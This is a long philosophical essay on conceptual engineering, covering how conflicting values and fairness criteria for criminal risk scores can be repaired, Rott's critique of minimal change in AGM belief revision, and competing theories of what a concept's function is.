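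In *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), Queloz says that people who adopt a concept become disposed to treat certain facts as reasons for belief or action. They can therefore ask what reasons they have for adopting it, which he calls reasons for reasons. For people who adopt Williams's concept of liberty, the parents' loss is a reason to think about compensation, but for those who adopt Dworkin's it isn't, at least not in the name of liberty. Since Queloz ties a concept's function to its users' present concerns, he thinks a conflict between two concepts can make them better when the concerns behind them conflict.

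### How people act on values that conflict

If nobody removes the conflict, people still have to decide what to do. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, contrasts this with deciding what to believe. Someone who finds that two of her beliefs about geography conflict knows that she has made a mistake, but if she finds that honesty and kindness require different things, she need not give up either. She judges which matters more in this case and acts on it. She still holds the other value, so she regrets going against it and may apologise or make amends. A government could likewise close the private schools but let the current pupils finish.

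A judgement between two values need not be arbitrary just because they have no common scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they are not exactly equal. Someone choosing between two equal careers could reasonably toss a coin, but if the careers are on a par, she can choose for a reason, by working out which of their merits matter more to her.

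This describes a person choosing a career better than it describes a judge deciding whom to detain. Defendants can expect judges to treat like cases alike, and that is hard to check if judges weigh the values afresh each time. Williams seems to have left room for this. Queloz notes that Williams could accept a demand that public authorities decide within a shared and consistent framework. Citizens could then argue in terms of conflicting values while officials apply consistent rules.

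People can live with a conflict between values as long as they can act on one and make some amends for the other. The conflict paralyses them if they may act only when every rule is satisfied, as in the case of the court with three rules of fairness. Scharp and Shapiro recommend replacing a concept because of this kind of paralysis.

### Conflict between two concepts and inconsistency within one

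The court's difficulty lies within a single concept, whereas Dworkin and Williams disagreed about a conflict between two. "Closing the schools promoted equality" and "closing the schools reduced liberty" can both be true, and neither concept contradicts itself. To get a contradiction, one has to add assumptions about duty:

1. The government ought to give children equal opportunities.
2. It ought to leave parents free to choose a private school.
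3. It cannot do both.

If a duty to do each of two things implies a duty to do both, the government ought to do both. If it can do whatever it ought to do, then it can do both, which contradicts the third claim. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Williams denied that two duties always imply a duty to do both. So a person can believe that both duties are real without giving up ordinary logic.

Queloz concludes from the dispute over liberty that inconsistent concepts can serve people better than consistent ones. The dispute supports only the weaker claim that two consistent concepts can serve people better if they conflict with each other. It gives no reason to keep a concept whose own rules are inconsistent.

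The court can, however, turn its problem into the more manageable kind by treating the three rules as three separate values and no longer requiring a score to be "fair" before using it. The judges would then choose the score whose faults do the least harm, and take extra care over the defendants those faults still harm. This keeps all three values but still repairs the old concept, because judges who used to reject every imperfect score would now use one.

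### Can an AI system assume that values cohere?

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that language models could overcome faults in their training data because truths form a connected web and lies don't fit into it. Queloz agrees that this could help where truths support one another. He uses an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single cross. A reader who knows that the cross is not in the top or bottom row, the middle column or the right-hand square of the middle row can work out that it is in the left-hand square of the middle row, even if nobody has written that down.

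If Berlin and Williams are right, a model gets less help of this kind with values. Even if equality should prevail over liberty in schooling, that doesn't mean it should in medicine. A developer who filters statements about values for consistency may also remove the conflicts that a model ought to represent.

Queloz discusses Kaleido, a system that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues designed in 2024 to represent such conflicts. Given a case such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it generates a hundred considerations, discards the irrelevant and repeated ones, and estimates whether each remaining one supports or opposes the act. But GPT-4 produced Kaleido's training data, so the relevance scores reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value in such a case, not how much that value matters to the person deciding.

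Queloz concludes only that values are harder to model than geography, and this conclusion depends on his pluralism. Even pluralists can accept that two cases alike in every relevant respect call for the same judgement, so a model can still use some judgements to check others. What a particular person values is also an ordinary fact, and her past choices are evidence of it. Queloz cites an experiment in which people rated GPT-4o's ethical advice above that of a *New York Times* ethics column. The experiment measured what readers thought of the advice, not whether it was right, but it suggests that models can learn a good deal about values even if values conflict.

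He also argues that nobody can hand over the final judgement of what matters most, because even a person who decides always to follow a system's advice must choose whether to act on it now or later. That argument is weak, since she could ask the system about the timing too. He is more convincing when he says that some choices, such as a choice of career, should be true to who the person is. But a ruling on detention shouldn't depend on who the judge is, so this gives no reason to keep a human in charge of what a court calls fair. Any such reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as from who has the authority to decide.

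Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, replies that the personal nature of such decisions is a reason to prefer general advisers to ones tailored to each user. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, takes up her point but argues that conflicts between values limit general advisers too. In a separate article, Queloz (2025) argues that AI models should be only as systematic as there is reason for them to be. By that standard, a program that applies a court's rules to defendants needs to be more consistent than one that reminds someone of the considerations on each side of a hard choice.

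## Does the instruction to change as little as possible pick out a repair?

A court that can't tolerate the conflict among its three rules of fairness has to choose a repair. Under the maxim of minimal change it should choose the smallest one, which helps only if some repairs are smaller than others. Rott proved in 2000 that no repair is smaller than any other on the most straightforward way of comparing them.

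### Why no revision is smaller than another

Rott's result is about how somebody revises her belief set when she learns a sentence that contradicts it. The revised set has to contain the new sentence, be consistent and include all its own consequences, and many different sets meet these conditions. One revision is a smaller change than another if the beliefs it adds or removes are only some of those the other adds or removes. Rott's Observation 1 is that, given any two different revisions, each adds or removes a belief that the other doesn't, so neither is the smaller change.

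To prove this, let K be the old belief set and α the new sentence, where K contains ¬α. Suppose there are two different revisions. At least one contains a sentence that the other lacks. Call that sentence ψ, and label the revisions K₁ and K₂ so that ψ is in K₂ but not in K₁.

- The sentence ¬α ∨ ψ is in K, because ¬α is, and in K₂, because ψ is. It can't be in K₁, since K₁ contains α and the two together would imply ψ. So K₁ loses a belief that K₂ keeps.
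- The sentence α ∧ ψ is in K₂. It isn't in K, which is consistent and contains ¬α, or in K₁, which lacks ψ. So K₂ gains a belief that K₁ does not.

Suppose a judge believes that a risk score is accurate and cheap, then learns that it isn't accurate. She could still believe that it is cheap, or she could stop having any view about its price. Keeping the belief looks like the smaller change, and it preserves others she would otherwise lose, such as "the score is accurate or cheap". But it also gives her a new belief, that the score is inaccurate but cheap, which she wouldn't acquire if she gave up her view about the price.

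By this measure, a judge who also concluded, for no reason, that the courthouse was on fire would not have made a larger change than a more sensible colleague who didn't. Both used to believe "the score is accurate or the courthouse is on fire" because they believed the first half. The colleague has to give that belief up, while the first judge keeps it.

Counting the changes doesn't help either. The two sentences about accuracy and price yield 16 logically different claims. The judge's attitude changes towards exactly eight of them, whether she keeps her view of the price, drops it or reverses it. Adding a question on which she starts with no opinion, such as whether the score's maker is a local firm, raises the number of claims to 256. Her attitude then changes towards 96 of them if she keeps her view of the price but only 72 if she drops it, so by this count dropping it is the smaller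 change.

This leaves two ways to read the maxim. If no revision is smaller than any other, the judge may choose whichever she likes. If she is cautious and keeps only what all the smallest revisions share, she makes what Rott calls an amnesic revision, which keeps only the new sentence and its consequences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the AGM postulates allow amnesic revisions. It also describes a remedy, dating back to work by Rohit Parikh in 1999, that roughly forbids a revision from changing beliefs on subjects unrelated to the new information. This would protect the judge's view of the price. But it doesn't help the court with three rules, because the court learns that the three can't all hold, and that concerns every one of them.

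### A weaker belief can outlast a stronger one

AGM can also use a ranking of beliefs by entrenchment, which its supporters often summarise as the rule that people should give up their least entrenched beliefs first. Rott's Observation 2 is that AGM itself doesn't follow this rule.

Suppose Tom believes that the bridge is open and, less firmly, that Ann will be late, because she often oversleeps. He is surest of all that she will be late if the bridge is closed. He then reads that the bridge is closed. Two of his old beliefs together imply that it is open:

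- Ann will be late.
- If Ann is late, the bridge is open.

The conditional sounds odd, but in classical logic it follows from Tom's belief that the bridge is open, so he holds it at least as firmly as that belief. He now has to give up the conditional, the belief that Ann will be late, or both. According to the slogan, he should give up the belief that Ann will be late, because it is less entrenched. Under AGM, he keeps that belief, which follows from the news together with his firmest belief, and drops the conditional. Surely he should, since a closed bridge is one more reason to expect her to be late.

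Rott proves that such a pair exists in any revision that isn't amnesic, provided the news contradicts a belief that is not among the least entrenched. The slogan holds when the two beliefs together amount only to the claim that the news is false. But in general, what happens to a belief depends on everything else that supports it, so one can't predict the outcome by comparing beliefs two at a time. This counts against the slogan more than against AGM, which yields a sensible result about Ann. Observation 1 is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use minimal change as a guide.

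### Four defences of the maxim

Rott considers four ways to rescue the idea that AGM is a theory of minimal change. One starts from contraction, where people only give up beliefs. Contractions are easy to compare by size, because one is smaller than another if it removes only some of the beliefs that the other removes. AGM builds a revision by contracting first and then adding the new sentence, so perhaps revisions can be compared by the size of their contractions.

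Rott answers that a smaller contraction need not produce a smaller revision once the new belief is added. If the judge gives up only her belief that the score is accurate, she contracts less than if she also gave up her belief that it is cheap. But when she adds that the score is inaccurate, the smaller contraction leaves her with the extra belief that it is inaccurate but cheap, and one can't say that she has ended up closer to where she began. The recovery postulate, which was supposed to express minimal change, has no effect on revision. As Schulte (2002) explains in *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, any revision that can be built from a contraction can also be built from one that satisfies recovery.

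Another defence relies on a theorem that Adam Grove published in 1988. According to the theorem, a way of revising beliefs satisfies the AGM postulates exactly when possible situations can be ordered by nearness so that the person always moves to the nearest ones in which the new sentence is true. In Schulte's example, somebody believes that three objects are all on a table, and counts a situation as nearer the fewer objects are off the table. If she learns that the first is off the table and the second is on it, she still believes that the third is on it.

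That looks like minimal change, but Rott replies that the postulates don't require her to keep any of her beliefs when the news contradicts them, so a theorem about the postulates can't show that she changes as little as possible. The theorem guarantees an ordering, but reading it as an ordering of closeness requires a further argument. If all the situations that fit the news are equally close, she has to treat them alike, and the revision is amnesic again.

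Schulte compares Grove's theorem to L. J. Savage's theorem that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms chooses as if to maximise expected utility. The comparison supports Rott, because Grove's theorem doesn't show which situations ought to count as near, just as Savage's doesn't show what anyone ought to want.

A more ambitious defence counts the ordering as part of the person's state of mind. A minimal change then disturbs the ordering as little as possible, and one can define this precisely. This causes trouble when people revise repeatedly, because each new belief enters at the lowest rank at which it can be held. In an example Rott takes from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, somebody with no beliefs learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and then that Fred is not a bird. She ends up with no view about whether he is red.

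The method can also preserve old beliefs for too long. Suppose somebody believes that Barney is French or Flemish, then learns that he isn't French, and then that he isn't Flemish. She keeps her original belief that he is one or the other, and concludes that he is French, despite having learned earlier that he isn't. A court that repaired its concepts in this way could reject one rule, then reject the alternative, and return to the first rule without having heard anything new in its favour.

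The last defence is that only true beliefs are worth keeping, so a revision should lose as few of them as possible. Rott shows that this requires the person to end up with an opinion about everything, because for any question she leaves open, another revision would keep some true belief that hers loses. He also shows that anyone who corrects a mistake loses some true beliefs, unless she comes to know everything. Suppose the judge wrongly believed that the score was accurate, and it was raining in Lima, though she had no view about that. She therefore also believed that the score was accurate or it was raining in Lima. This belief was true because it was raining, but she loses it when she corrects her mistake about the score.

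Nobody should mind losing that truth, because it is unimportant. But we cannot tell which truths are important by logic or by counting truths. Rott says that people may hope to trade less important truths for more important ones, but that nobody can settle this in advance.

Truth can still be a reason to be more or less conservative. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that a method called minimal revision can't learn everything that less conservative methods can. It succeeds in many settings, for instance when there are finitely many possibilities and the data include both positive and negative cases, though some of the results fail when the data may contain errors. Success also depends on how the learner initially ranks the possibilities. Schulte describes a player in an endlessly repeated game who believes that his opponent will eventually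 cooperate. No finite run of betrayals contradicts this belief, so under AGM he never gives it up. If he had started out believing that his opponent would always betray him, he would have corrected that belief the first time she cooperated.

Rott denies that AGM rests on minimal change, though it is still commonly described that way. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, lists minimal change among the model's central ideas. Rott takes no side on whether people ought to be conservative about their beliefs, so a judge can still have good reasons to be conservative about "fair", but she can't rely on AGM to identify which changes are small.

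### Losses and additions

Schulte's account helps explain why Observation 1 holds. He treats losing beliefs and gaining them as two separate kinds of change to minimize. A revision is Pareto-minimal if no other revision that includes the news makes less of one kind of change without making more of the other. He borrows the idea from economics, where an allocation is Pareto-optimal if nobody could have more without somebody else having less.

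Requiring a revision to be Pareto-minimal rules out some revisions when the news is consistent with the old beliefs. If the judge has no view about who made the score and learns that it was a local firm, she may not also conclude that the courthouse is on fire, because she could avoid that new belief without giving up any old belief. But when the news contradicts her beliefs, every revision is Pareto-minimal, since she can avoid a loss only by accepting some addition. Schulte notes that Rott found this part of the result independently.

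A judge who cares only about avoiding additions to her beliefs is back at the extreme of amnesic revision, and one who cares only about avoiding losses is back at the other extreme, with an opinion about everything. AGM gives priority to avoiding losses when the new information is consistent with the old beliefs, but allows any balance between losses and additions when it isn't. Schulte thinks there ought to be a principled reason for treating the two situations so differently.

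People repair a concept when they learn something that contradicts its rules, and in that situation the instruction to change as little as possible normally allows any balance. It gives definite advice mainly when nothing needs repair.

### Where one rule ends and the next begins

Belief bases avoid the problem. If the judge's base lists just two sentences, "the score is accurate" and "the score is cheap", then removing the first is a smaller change than removing both. Keeping "the score is accurate or the courthouse is on fire" doesn't make her change any smaller, because that sentence was never on the list. Schulte reports that the minimal consistent revisions of a base are exactly those that remove no more from the list than necessary and then add the new information.

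But the result now depends on how the list divides up what she believes. Let A be the rule of equal precision, B equal false positive rates and C equal false negative rates. As before, the court treats it as settled that base rates differ and that some score it could obtain is fair. It could write its rules down in several ways, all of which demand exactly the same of a score:

| The court's list | The smallest repairs |
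|---|---|
| A; B; C | keep A and B, A and C, or B and C |
| A; B ∧ C | keep A alone, or B and C |
| A ∧ B; C | keep A and B, or C alone |
| A ∧ B ∧ C | keep nothing |

If the court joins the two error-rate rules into one, it can no longer keep equal precision together with just one of them. It can now keep equal precision alone, which would previously have meant giving up more than necessary. With three separate rules, COMPAS was unfair on every repair, so the court could reject it without choosing one. With the two rules joined, COMPAS is fair under the repair that keeps only equal precision, if its maker is right that its high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both groups. The court then has to choose a repair before it can reject the tool.

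The difficulty remains even if we count the sentences removed. *On the use of evidence theory in belief base revision* (2020) describes methods that remove as few sentences as possible. On the list with A and B ∧ C, dropping both error-rate rules (B ∧ C) would count as removing one sentence, the same as dropping equal precision (A).

Konieczny, Lang and Marquis discuss the general point in *Reasoning under inconsistency*. When sentences are consistent with each other, listing them separately has the same consequences as joining them with "and". When they conflict, the two usually lead to different conclusions, so the comma in a list is not equivalent to "and".

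Researchers on fairness write the rules down in different ways. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) presents "equalized odds", which requires both error rates to be equal, as a single criterion. A court that took its list of criteria from that paper would see a conflict between two criteria and give up one of them. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) also says that equalized odds conflicts with equal precision when base rates differ, but adds that equal precision is compatible with a weaker criterion, which equalises only false negative rates (the share of true cases that a score misses). To find that option, a court would first have to split equalized odds into its two requirements.

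A defender of belief bases can reply that the division isn't arbitrary, because it records how people hold their beliefs. Chopra, Georgatos and Parikh make a similar point in *Relevance Sensitive Non-Monotonic Inference on Belief Sequences*. If somebody received two claims separately, evidence against one need not count against the other, but if she received them as a single claim, evidence against either half undermines the whole.

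This reply is reasonable and may settle some cases. If the court adopted both error-rate rules because people who behave alike should run the same risk of error, it makes sense to treat them as a single rule, to be kept or dropped as a whole. If it adopted one to protect harmless defendants and the other to protect future victims, they are two rules. But the court can't divide up its list correctly until it knows why it has the rules, and by then it already knows a good deal about what the concept is for.

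### Putting the purpose into the ranking

A defender of minimal change can best reply by accepting all of this and saying that the maxim was never meant to work alone. AGM allows a ranking or a selection function, and either can represent what a concept is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains "more entrenched" partly as more useful in inquiry or deliberation. So if the court wants people who behave alike to run the same risk of error, it can rank equal precision below the two error-rate rules, and the smallest repair will then also serve that purpose.

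The court could instead add its purpose to the base as a sentence and treat it as settled. Minimal change would again remove only equal precision.

This reply works, and it shows that conservatives and conceptual engineers can agree about which repair to make. The maxim also helps to choose a repair when the purpose allows more than one. If the court cares only that harmless people run the same risk of detention, its purpose requires only equal false positive rates, so an engineer might drop both of the other rules. Minimal change requires the court to keep one of them, which is sensible if it suspects that its rules do some good that nobody has stated.

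But in the reply the ranking determines the repair, and somebody has to supply the ranking. Schulte allows that equally rational people may measure the distance between theories differently. A more elaborate measure doesn't change this, as Straccia and Casini's *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures* (2024) shows. They measure the information in a sentence by how improbable it is, and choose the revision that carries the least surprise. Their method needs a probability for every possible situation before it starts, and they prove that with suitable inputs it can reproduce any AGM revision.

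If all eight combinations of true and false for the court's three rules are equally probable, the measure gives a tie, because each pair of rules holds in two of the eight and so carries two bits of information. Breaking the tie requires making one combination more probable than another. Past observations could supply such a probability for the colour of a bird. It is much less clear what, apart from an argument about fairness, would make it probable that fairness requires equal error rates rather than equal precision.

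None of this matters much if everybody agrees about the purpose. A legislature could state it in a statute, and judges could then apply the maxim without deciding anything important. It matters when people disagree about the purpose, as ProPublica and Northpointe did about COMPAS. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all.

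Suppose the court writes both purposes into its base: people who behave alike should run the same risk of error, and a flag should be equally strong evidence about anyone. These purposes conflict for the same reason as the rules did. There are two smallest repairs, each of which gives up one purpose, and the maxim gives no reason to choose one over the other. The court could rank the purposes, but the two sides would disagree about that ranking too. It could also merge a ranking from each side, as some formal methods do, but then the two sides would have to agree on how much weight each gets.

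A vote or a ruling by a higher court could end the dispute. But to repair the concept they already have, rather than pick a new one, the judges need some reason to think that one of these purposes is what "fair" was for.

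## What settles what a concept is for?

The purpose of "fair" might be either to ensure that people who behave alike run the same risk of error, or to make a flag equally strong evidence about anyone. To choose between these, the court's judges need to know what kind of fact gives a concept its purpose. It could be a fact about why people kept the word, what it does in the legal system, what people want from it now, or what it ought to do for them. Philosophers have defended each answer, and the answers can lead to different repairs.

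Queloz calls this the function specification problem and credits Herman Cappelen with raising it. Any concept has countless effects, which vary with the context. Someone who calls a decision fair may be ending a quarrel, consoling the loser or flattering the judge. Cappelen thinks the only safe answer is that "fair" lets people talk about what is fair, which is true but uninformative. To give a more informative answer, we have to choose some effects and ignore the rest, and the choice looks arbitrary.

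We can often tell what an ordinary tool is for from what its designer intended. Jorem (2022) points out in *The good, the bad and the insignificant* that somebody could use a fork as a murder weapon, but people made forks for eating. This doesn't help much with concepts, because probably nobody designed "fair", and if somebody did, we don't know what they intended or whether they meant well.

### What kept the concept in use, and what it does in a system

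Biologists can say what a heart is for although nobody designed it. A heart pumps blood, gives off heat and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function. On the etiological account, this is because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. The philosopher Mona Simion has adapted the account to concepts. In her version, a concept's function is to produce an effect if using the concept had that effect in the past, the effect benefited the users, and this benefit helps explain why people still have the concept.

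Suppose a historian finds that courts kept calling their decisions fair mainly because this made the losing side less likely to resist, which helped to keep the peace. The etiological function of "fair" would then be to win acceptance. The judges might be surprised to learn this, and it would not directly support either of their two purposes. They would have to adopt whichever rule the public found more acceptable, and a score that only looked fair might win acceptance just as well.

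A system function is what a part contributes to some capacity of a larger system. A fuel injector delivers the fuel that an engine needs to produce power, and it has this function whatever its history. Haslanger has applied this idea to social systems and Thomasson to language. In the court, "fair" might mark the scores that staff can use without asking a judge, which helps the court get through its cases. But the court also belongs to a penal system and to a democracy, and "fair" may contribute something different to each. Somebody has to choose a system and one of its capacities before the word has a definite function.

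### Why let a repaired concept guide you?

Someone can understand a concept without living by it. A person who doesn't observe the Sabbath can still know when it falls and what it forbids. Likewise, a judge could know exactly which scores the repaired "fair" applies to and ignore the word when she decides a case. If the court wants the concept to guide her, she needs a reason to let it, and Queloz calls supplying that reason the authority problem. As he argued against Dworkin's definition of liberty, a new concept's consistency is a sufficient reason only where people mainly want consistency.

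Etiological functions don't reliably provide a reason either. An effect may explain why we have a concept even if no one should want that effect now. Austin valued ordinary language because it contains the distinctions that "men have found worth drawing". Queloz remarks that a radical feminist critic such as Catharine MacKinnon would hardly conclude that we should fit our concepts even more closely to men's ends. A defender of the etiological account can answer that people have recently kept some concepts because they were useful for criticising others, and that this is part of those concepts' history too. Queloz grants this, but the account still leaves out any concern so new that no concept has yet served it.

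He makes the same objection to system functions. If "fair" helps the court get through its cases, that gives a reason to use the word only to someone who wants the court to do so.

These objections show that a reformer who has found a concept's etiological or system function still has to ask whether that function is worth serving. Such functions may still be real, and historians and sociologists may still have reason to look for them.

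### Functions relative to what people care about

Queloz proposes to start from the concerns people have now, by which he means their needs, interests, desires, projects, aims and aspirations. A concept has the concern-relative function of producing an effect if and only if three conditions hold:

1. Its users now have a concern of a certain type.
2. In favourable circumstances, applying the concept produces the effect.
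3. In favourable circumstances, the effect helps to satisfy a concern of that type.

The concerns must also be ones the users would endorse on reflection. This excludes a concern that somebody tricked them into having and that they would drop once they found out. The concept need not have produced the effect yet, so a reformer can apply the definition to a concept nobody has used.

This account deals with the authority problem because you have some reason to use a concept that serves your concerns. You usually don't need to think about that reason when you use the concept. For example, we have reason to use the concept of fire because we want to stay unharmed. Once we use it, we treat smoke and heat as reasons to think there is a fire, and the fire as a reason to keep away. Similarly, a judge can reject a score simply because it is unfair. The concern that "fair" serves may itself be a moral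 one.

The account has more trouble choosing between the court's two purposes. A harmless defendant wants to face no greater risk of mistaken detention than other harmless people, and a concept of fairness that requires equal false positive rates serves this concern. A judge who has to act on flags wants them to be equally reliable for everyone, and a concept that requires equal precision serves that concern. Both concerns could easily survive reflection, and each concept would then have authority for one person and perhaps not for the other.

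Queloz accepts this result. For him, authority is a relation between a concept, a user and a concern, so two groups can disagree about which concept to use without either being confused. He adds that people who know their concerns differ may also share a concern to respect those differences, and that some concepts serve this shared concern. This was part of Williams's case for a concept of liberty that lets the losing side say what it has lost. Such a concern might lead the court to record whose interests a score sacrifices, but it wouldn't settle which score to use.

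Concerns can also conflict within one person. Queloz discusses a gay man in a violently homophobic society, who is safer if he behaves as the concept of a "real man" prescribes. Ignoring the concept would be dangerous, but he can't fully embrace it without betraying other concerns, such as being authentic. Queloz suggests that he might let it guide him only where his safety depends on it. So even a genuine concern-relative function gives a user only some reason to adopt a concept, and other reasons can outweigh it.

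### Functions relative to good reasons

Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024), in *Conceptual Engineering: For What Matters*, think that Queloz has answered the wrong question. People who ask why they should adopt a concept may want a reason they could come to accept from their own point of view, or they may want to know whether there is a good reason to adopt it, even if some of them will never see it. Queloz's account provides the first kind of reason, but Köhler and Veluwenkamp argue that a reformer should look for the second.

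Köhler and Veluwenkamp imagine a community whose concept of marriage excludes same-sex couples. There is decisive reason to change the concept to include them. But some members care about things the change would not serve and might even frustrate, and they would still care about those things after reflection. Nobody can offer these members a reason for the change based on what they care about. Köhler and Veluwenkamp find it hard to see why this should stop the community from changing the concept.

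One could reply that such people always have some other concern to appeal to, such as wanting to live in a peaceful community. Köhler and Veluwenkamp answer that the case for including same-sex couples doesn't depend on whether this happens to be so. They therefore define function differently. A concept has the normative function of producing an effect if and only if:

1. Applying the concept produces the effect in a relevant range of circumstances.
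2. The users have a normative reason to think and speak with the concept because it produces the effect in those circumstances.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of something, whether or not anyone recognises it. It may be moral, prudential or epistemic. If a concept has several normative functions, the reformer should be guided mainly by the one that gives the strongest reason to have the concept. Other considerations still limit the design. A knife is for cutting, but a good designer also thinks about safety and avoids toxic materials.

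Whether the two accounts differ in practice depends partly on an older dispute about reasons. Some philosophers, including Williams, hold that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with their existing motivations. If that is right, nobody has a normative reason to use a concept that serves none of their concerns, and the two accounts pick out the same functions. Köhler and Veluwenkamp reject this view because it seems to excuse people with perverse motives too easily.

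Another objection is that reformers who ignore what people can accept will end up imposing concepts on them. Köhler and Veluwenkamp reply that a government doesn't have to justify each tax to every taxpayer on grounds the taxpayer accepts. It needs a fair procedure for deciding on taxes, and people could likewise use a justifiable procedure to decide which concepts to adopt. This is a good reply for a court, which has such procedures. But it separates what a concept is for from who may change it, so a reformer who is right about a concept's function may still have no authority to change the concept.

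The marriage example is convincing, but it stipulates that there is decisive reason for the change. In a real dispute, people usually disagree about whether there is such a reason. ProPublica and Northpointe could each say that the normative function of "fair" is the one its own rule serves. Köhler and Veluwenkamp think people can discover normative reasons by the ordinary methods of moral inquiry, and perhaps they can. But the judges hoped that knowing the purpose of "fair" would help them settle a moral argument, and on this account they have to settle it before they can know the purpose.

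A normative function also doesn't have to be anything the users wanted. It would therefore be a poor guide for the trustees carrying out the benefactor's request to promote liberty, even if she could have cared about something more important.

### Do we need a theory of function at all?

Jorem doubts that any general account of what concepts are for will do what reformers want. On an everyday understanding, a concept's functions are just the things people use it for, and a repair need not preserve all of these. Before 2006, astronomers used the concept of a planet to classify nine objects in the solar system. A new definition then required a planet to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which excluded Pluto. The concept no longer grouped those nine objects together, but this didn't make the new definition unacceptable.

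Other uses are harmful. American law once defined rape so that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. The definition protected wrongdoers from punishment, and reformers changed it to end that protection. A theory of function should therefore tell reformers which uses to preserve. Jorem calls this the selection problem and argues that none of the technical definitions of function he considers solves it, including proper functions (a kind of etiological function) and system functions. The etiological account would struggle with the old law. If the definition survived because it protected husbands, protecting husbands was its etiological function.

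Jorem concludes that people have to assess functions case by case, but he thinks every concept has some functions that a repair should respect. The philosopher Edward Craig proposed that people use the concept of knowledge to flag approved sources of information, and Jorem agrees that a revised concept would be worse if people couldn't use it this way. He denies only that we can use a definition of "function" to determine in advance which uses are important.

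Riggs (2021), in *Deflating the functional turn in conceptual engineering*, goes further and recommends that we give up the search for a substantive theory of function and ask what matters to us in a particular inquiry. Suppose a couple argue about whether an emotional affair counts as cheating. Most people have no opinion about why the concept of cheating has persisted or what it contributes to a social system, so the couple can't be arguing about which behaviour the word should cover to perform its function in either sense.

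Köhler and Veluwenkamp answer that the couple do have views about the concept's normative function. They know that "cheating" marks behaviour that undermines a romantic relationship, but disagree about whether an emotional affair does that. This seems right about the couple. But Riggs's terms describe their disagreement equally well, as one about what matters in a relationship, and it isn't clear what calling this a function adds.

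If the court follows Riggs and takes "what the concept is for" to mean only what matters in this inquiry, a consultant who wants to replace every rule can say that other things matter now. An etiological function, the reason people kept the word, would at least restrain him, because he can't change it. The judges can require him to explain why the old uses no longer matter, but they will have to assess his explanation themselves.

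### Tools and needs

Kazankov (2025), in *On What Matters in Assessing Concepts*, thinks we can narrow down a concept's functions by treating it like other tools. People use rulers to measure things, open envelopes and scrape off dust. Few would throw their ruler away if dust stopped bothering them, but many might if they no longer needed to measure anything. On his account, a word's function for a group consists of the effects that would help satisfy the concerns central to the group's motivation for keeping the word. This motivation can be unconscious and can differ between groups.

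He uses the word "afterlife" to show how this differs from the etiological account. In his example, a community introduced the word, and kept it, because it eased the fear of death. Therapy then cures everyone of that fear, and they keep the word to promise that good and bad deeds will get what they deserve. A comforting story in which everybody is forgiven would serve the word's historical function but defeat its current purpose.

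Kazankov also allows a word's function to include effects that it can't produce. Many people once used "race" to pick out groups with different biological essences, but no such essences exist. Queloz's definition excludes this function because applying the word could never produce the effect. Kazankov thinks we need to include it to understand and criticise what those speakers were doing. He has a similar objection to normative functions, which is that no concept could have a thoroughly bad one. Köhler and Veluwenkamp can reply that they are saying what reformers should aim for, and reformers should not aim for something thoroughly bad.

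The court's concept of fairness may also have had an impossible function. If the judges kept the word "fair" mainly to pick out scores that satisfy all three rules, then that was its function for them, and no score they can obtain satisfies all three. Kazankov's account would then explain why the judges were attached to the word, but they would have to look elsewhere for a purpose that a repair could serve.

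Queloz (2026), in *Needs of the Mind*, advocates starting from the concepts people now need rather than from functions or goals. Such needs arise from the combination of people's concerns, capacities and circumstances. People can have such a need without knowing it or wanting it, as when a new technology puts them in a situation that their old concepts don't fit. Queloz's example is privacy, but the court's problem has the same structure. The judges care about error rates and precision, they can't predict perfectly who will reoffend, and base rates differ between groups. If any one of these were not so, they would not need to choose between the rules.

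This explains why the court needs a new concept even if the old one served it well for years. It doesn't determine which concept the court needs, because the need comes partly from the judges' concerns, which still conflict.

Marchiori (2025), in *Conceptual affordances*, suggests that reformers should also consider what a concept enables particular people to do, including things nobody intended. If the court required equal false positive rates, for example, a supplier could comply by making more mistakes about the group that had fared better. The judges could consider such effects when choosing between two definitions that serve their purpose equally well, and they might also limit the total number of mistakes.

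### Finding a purpose by imagining an origin

The accounts so far define a purpose but give no method for finding it. One method is pragmatic genealogy, which explains a concept by telling a partly imaginary story about why people would have come to need it. Craig used it in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). He began with people who have hardly any concepts but need true beliefs about their surroundings to survive. Some are better placed than others, as when somebody up a tree can see a predator that those below can't. The others therefore need a way to pick out good informants.

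In Craig's story, each person at first cares only about who can help her now. But people also recommend informants to one another and store information for later, when they may need it for something more important. So they want a standard that doesn't depend on one person's present needs, and they end up with a concept close to our concept of knowledge. Craig didn't claim that this happened at a particular time. The story supports his view of the concept's purpose if almost any human group would have these needs and a concept that met them would look much like ours.

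Williams gave a similar account of truthfulness in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). People who share information need one another to be accurate and sincere. But if everybody told the truth only when it benefited them, nobody could rely on anyone, so the practice works only if people value truthfulness for its own sake. In *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), Queloz calls functions like this self-effacing, because people serve them best without trying to. So we can't always learn what a concept is for by asking its users why they care about it.

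In *From Paradigm-Based Explanation to Pragmatic Genealogy*, Queloz (2020) defends the genealogical method against the suggestion that philosophers could study typical present-day uses of a concept directly, and proposes criteria for when the method is worth using. It seems most promising where later history has hidden a concept's original point. Williams's concept of liberty, for example, starts from the concern not to be in somebody else's power, but it takes a good deal of political history to get from there to the concept that citizens of a modern democracy use.

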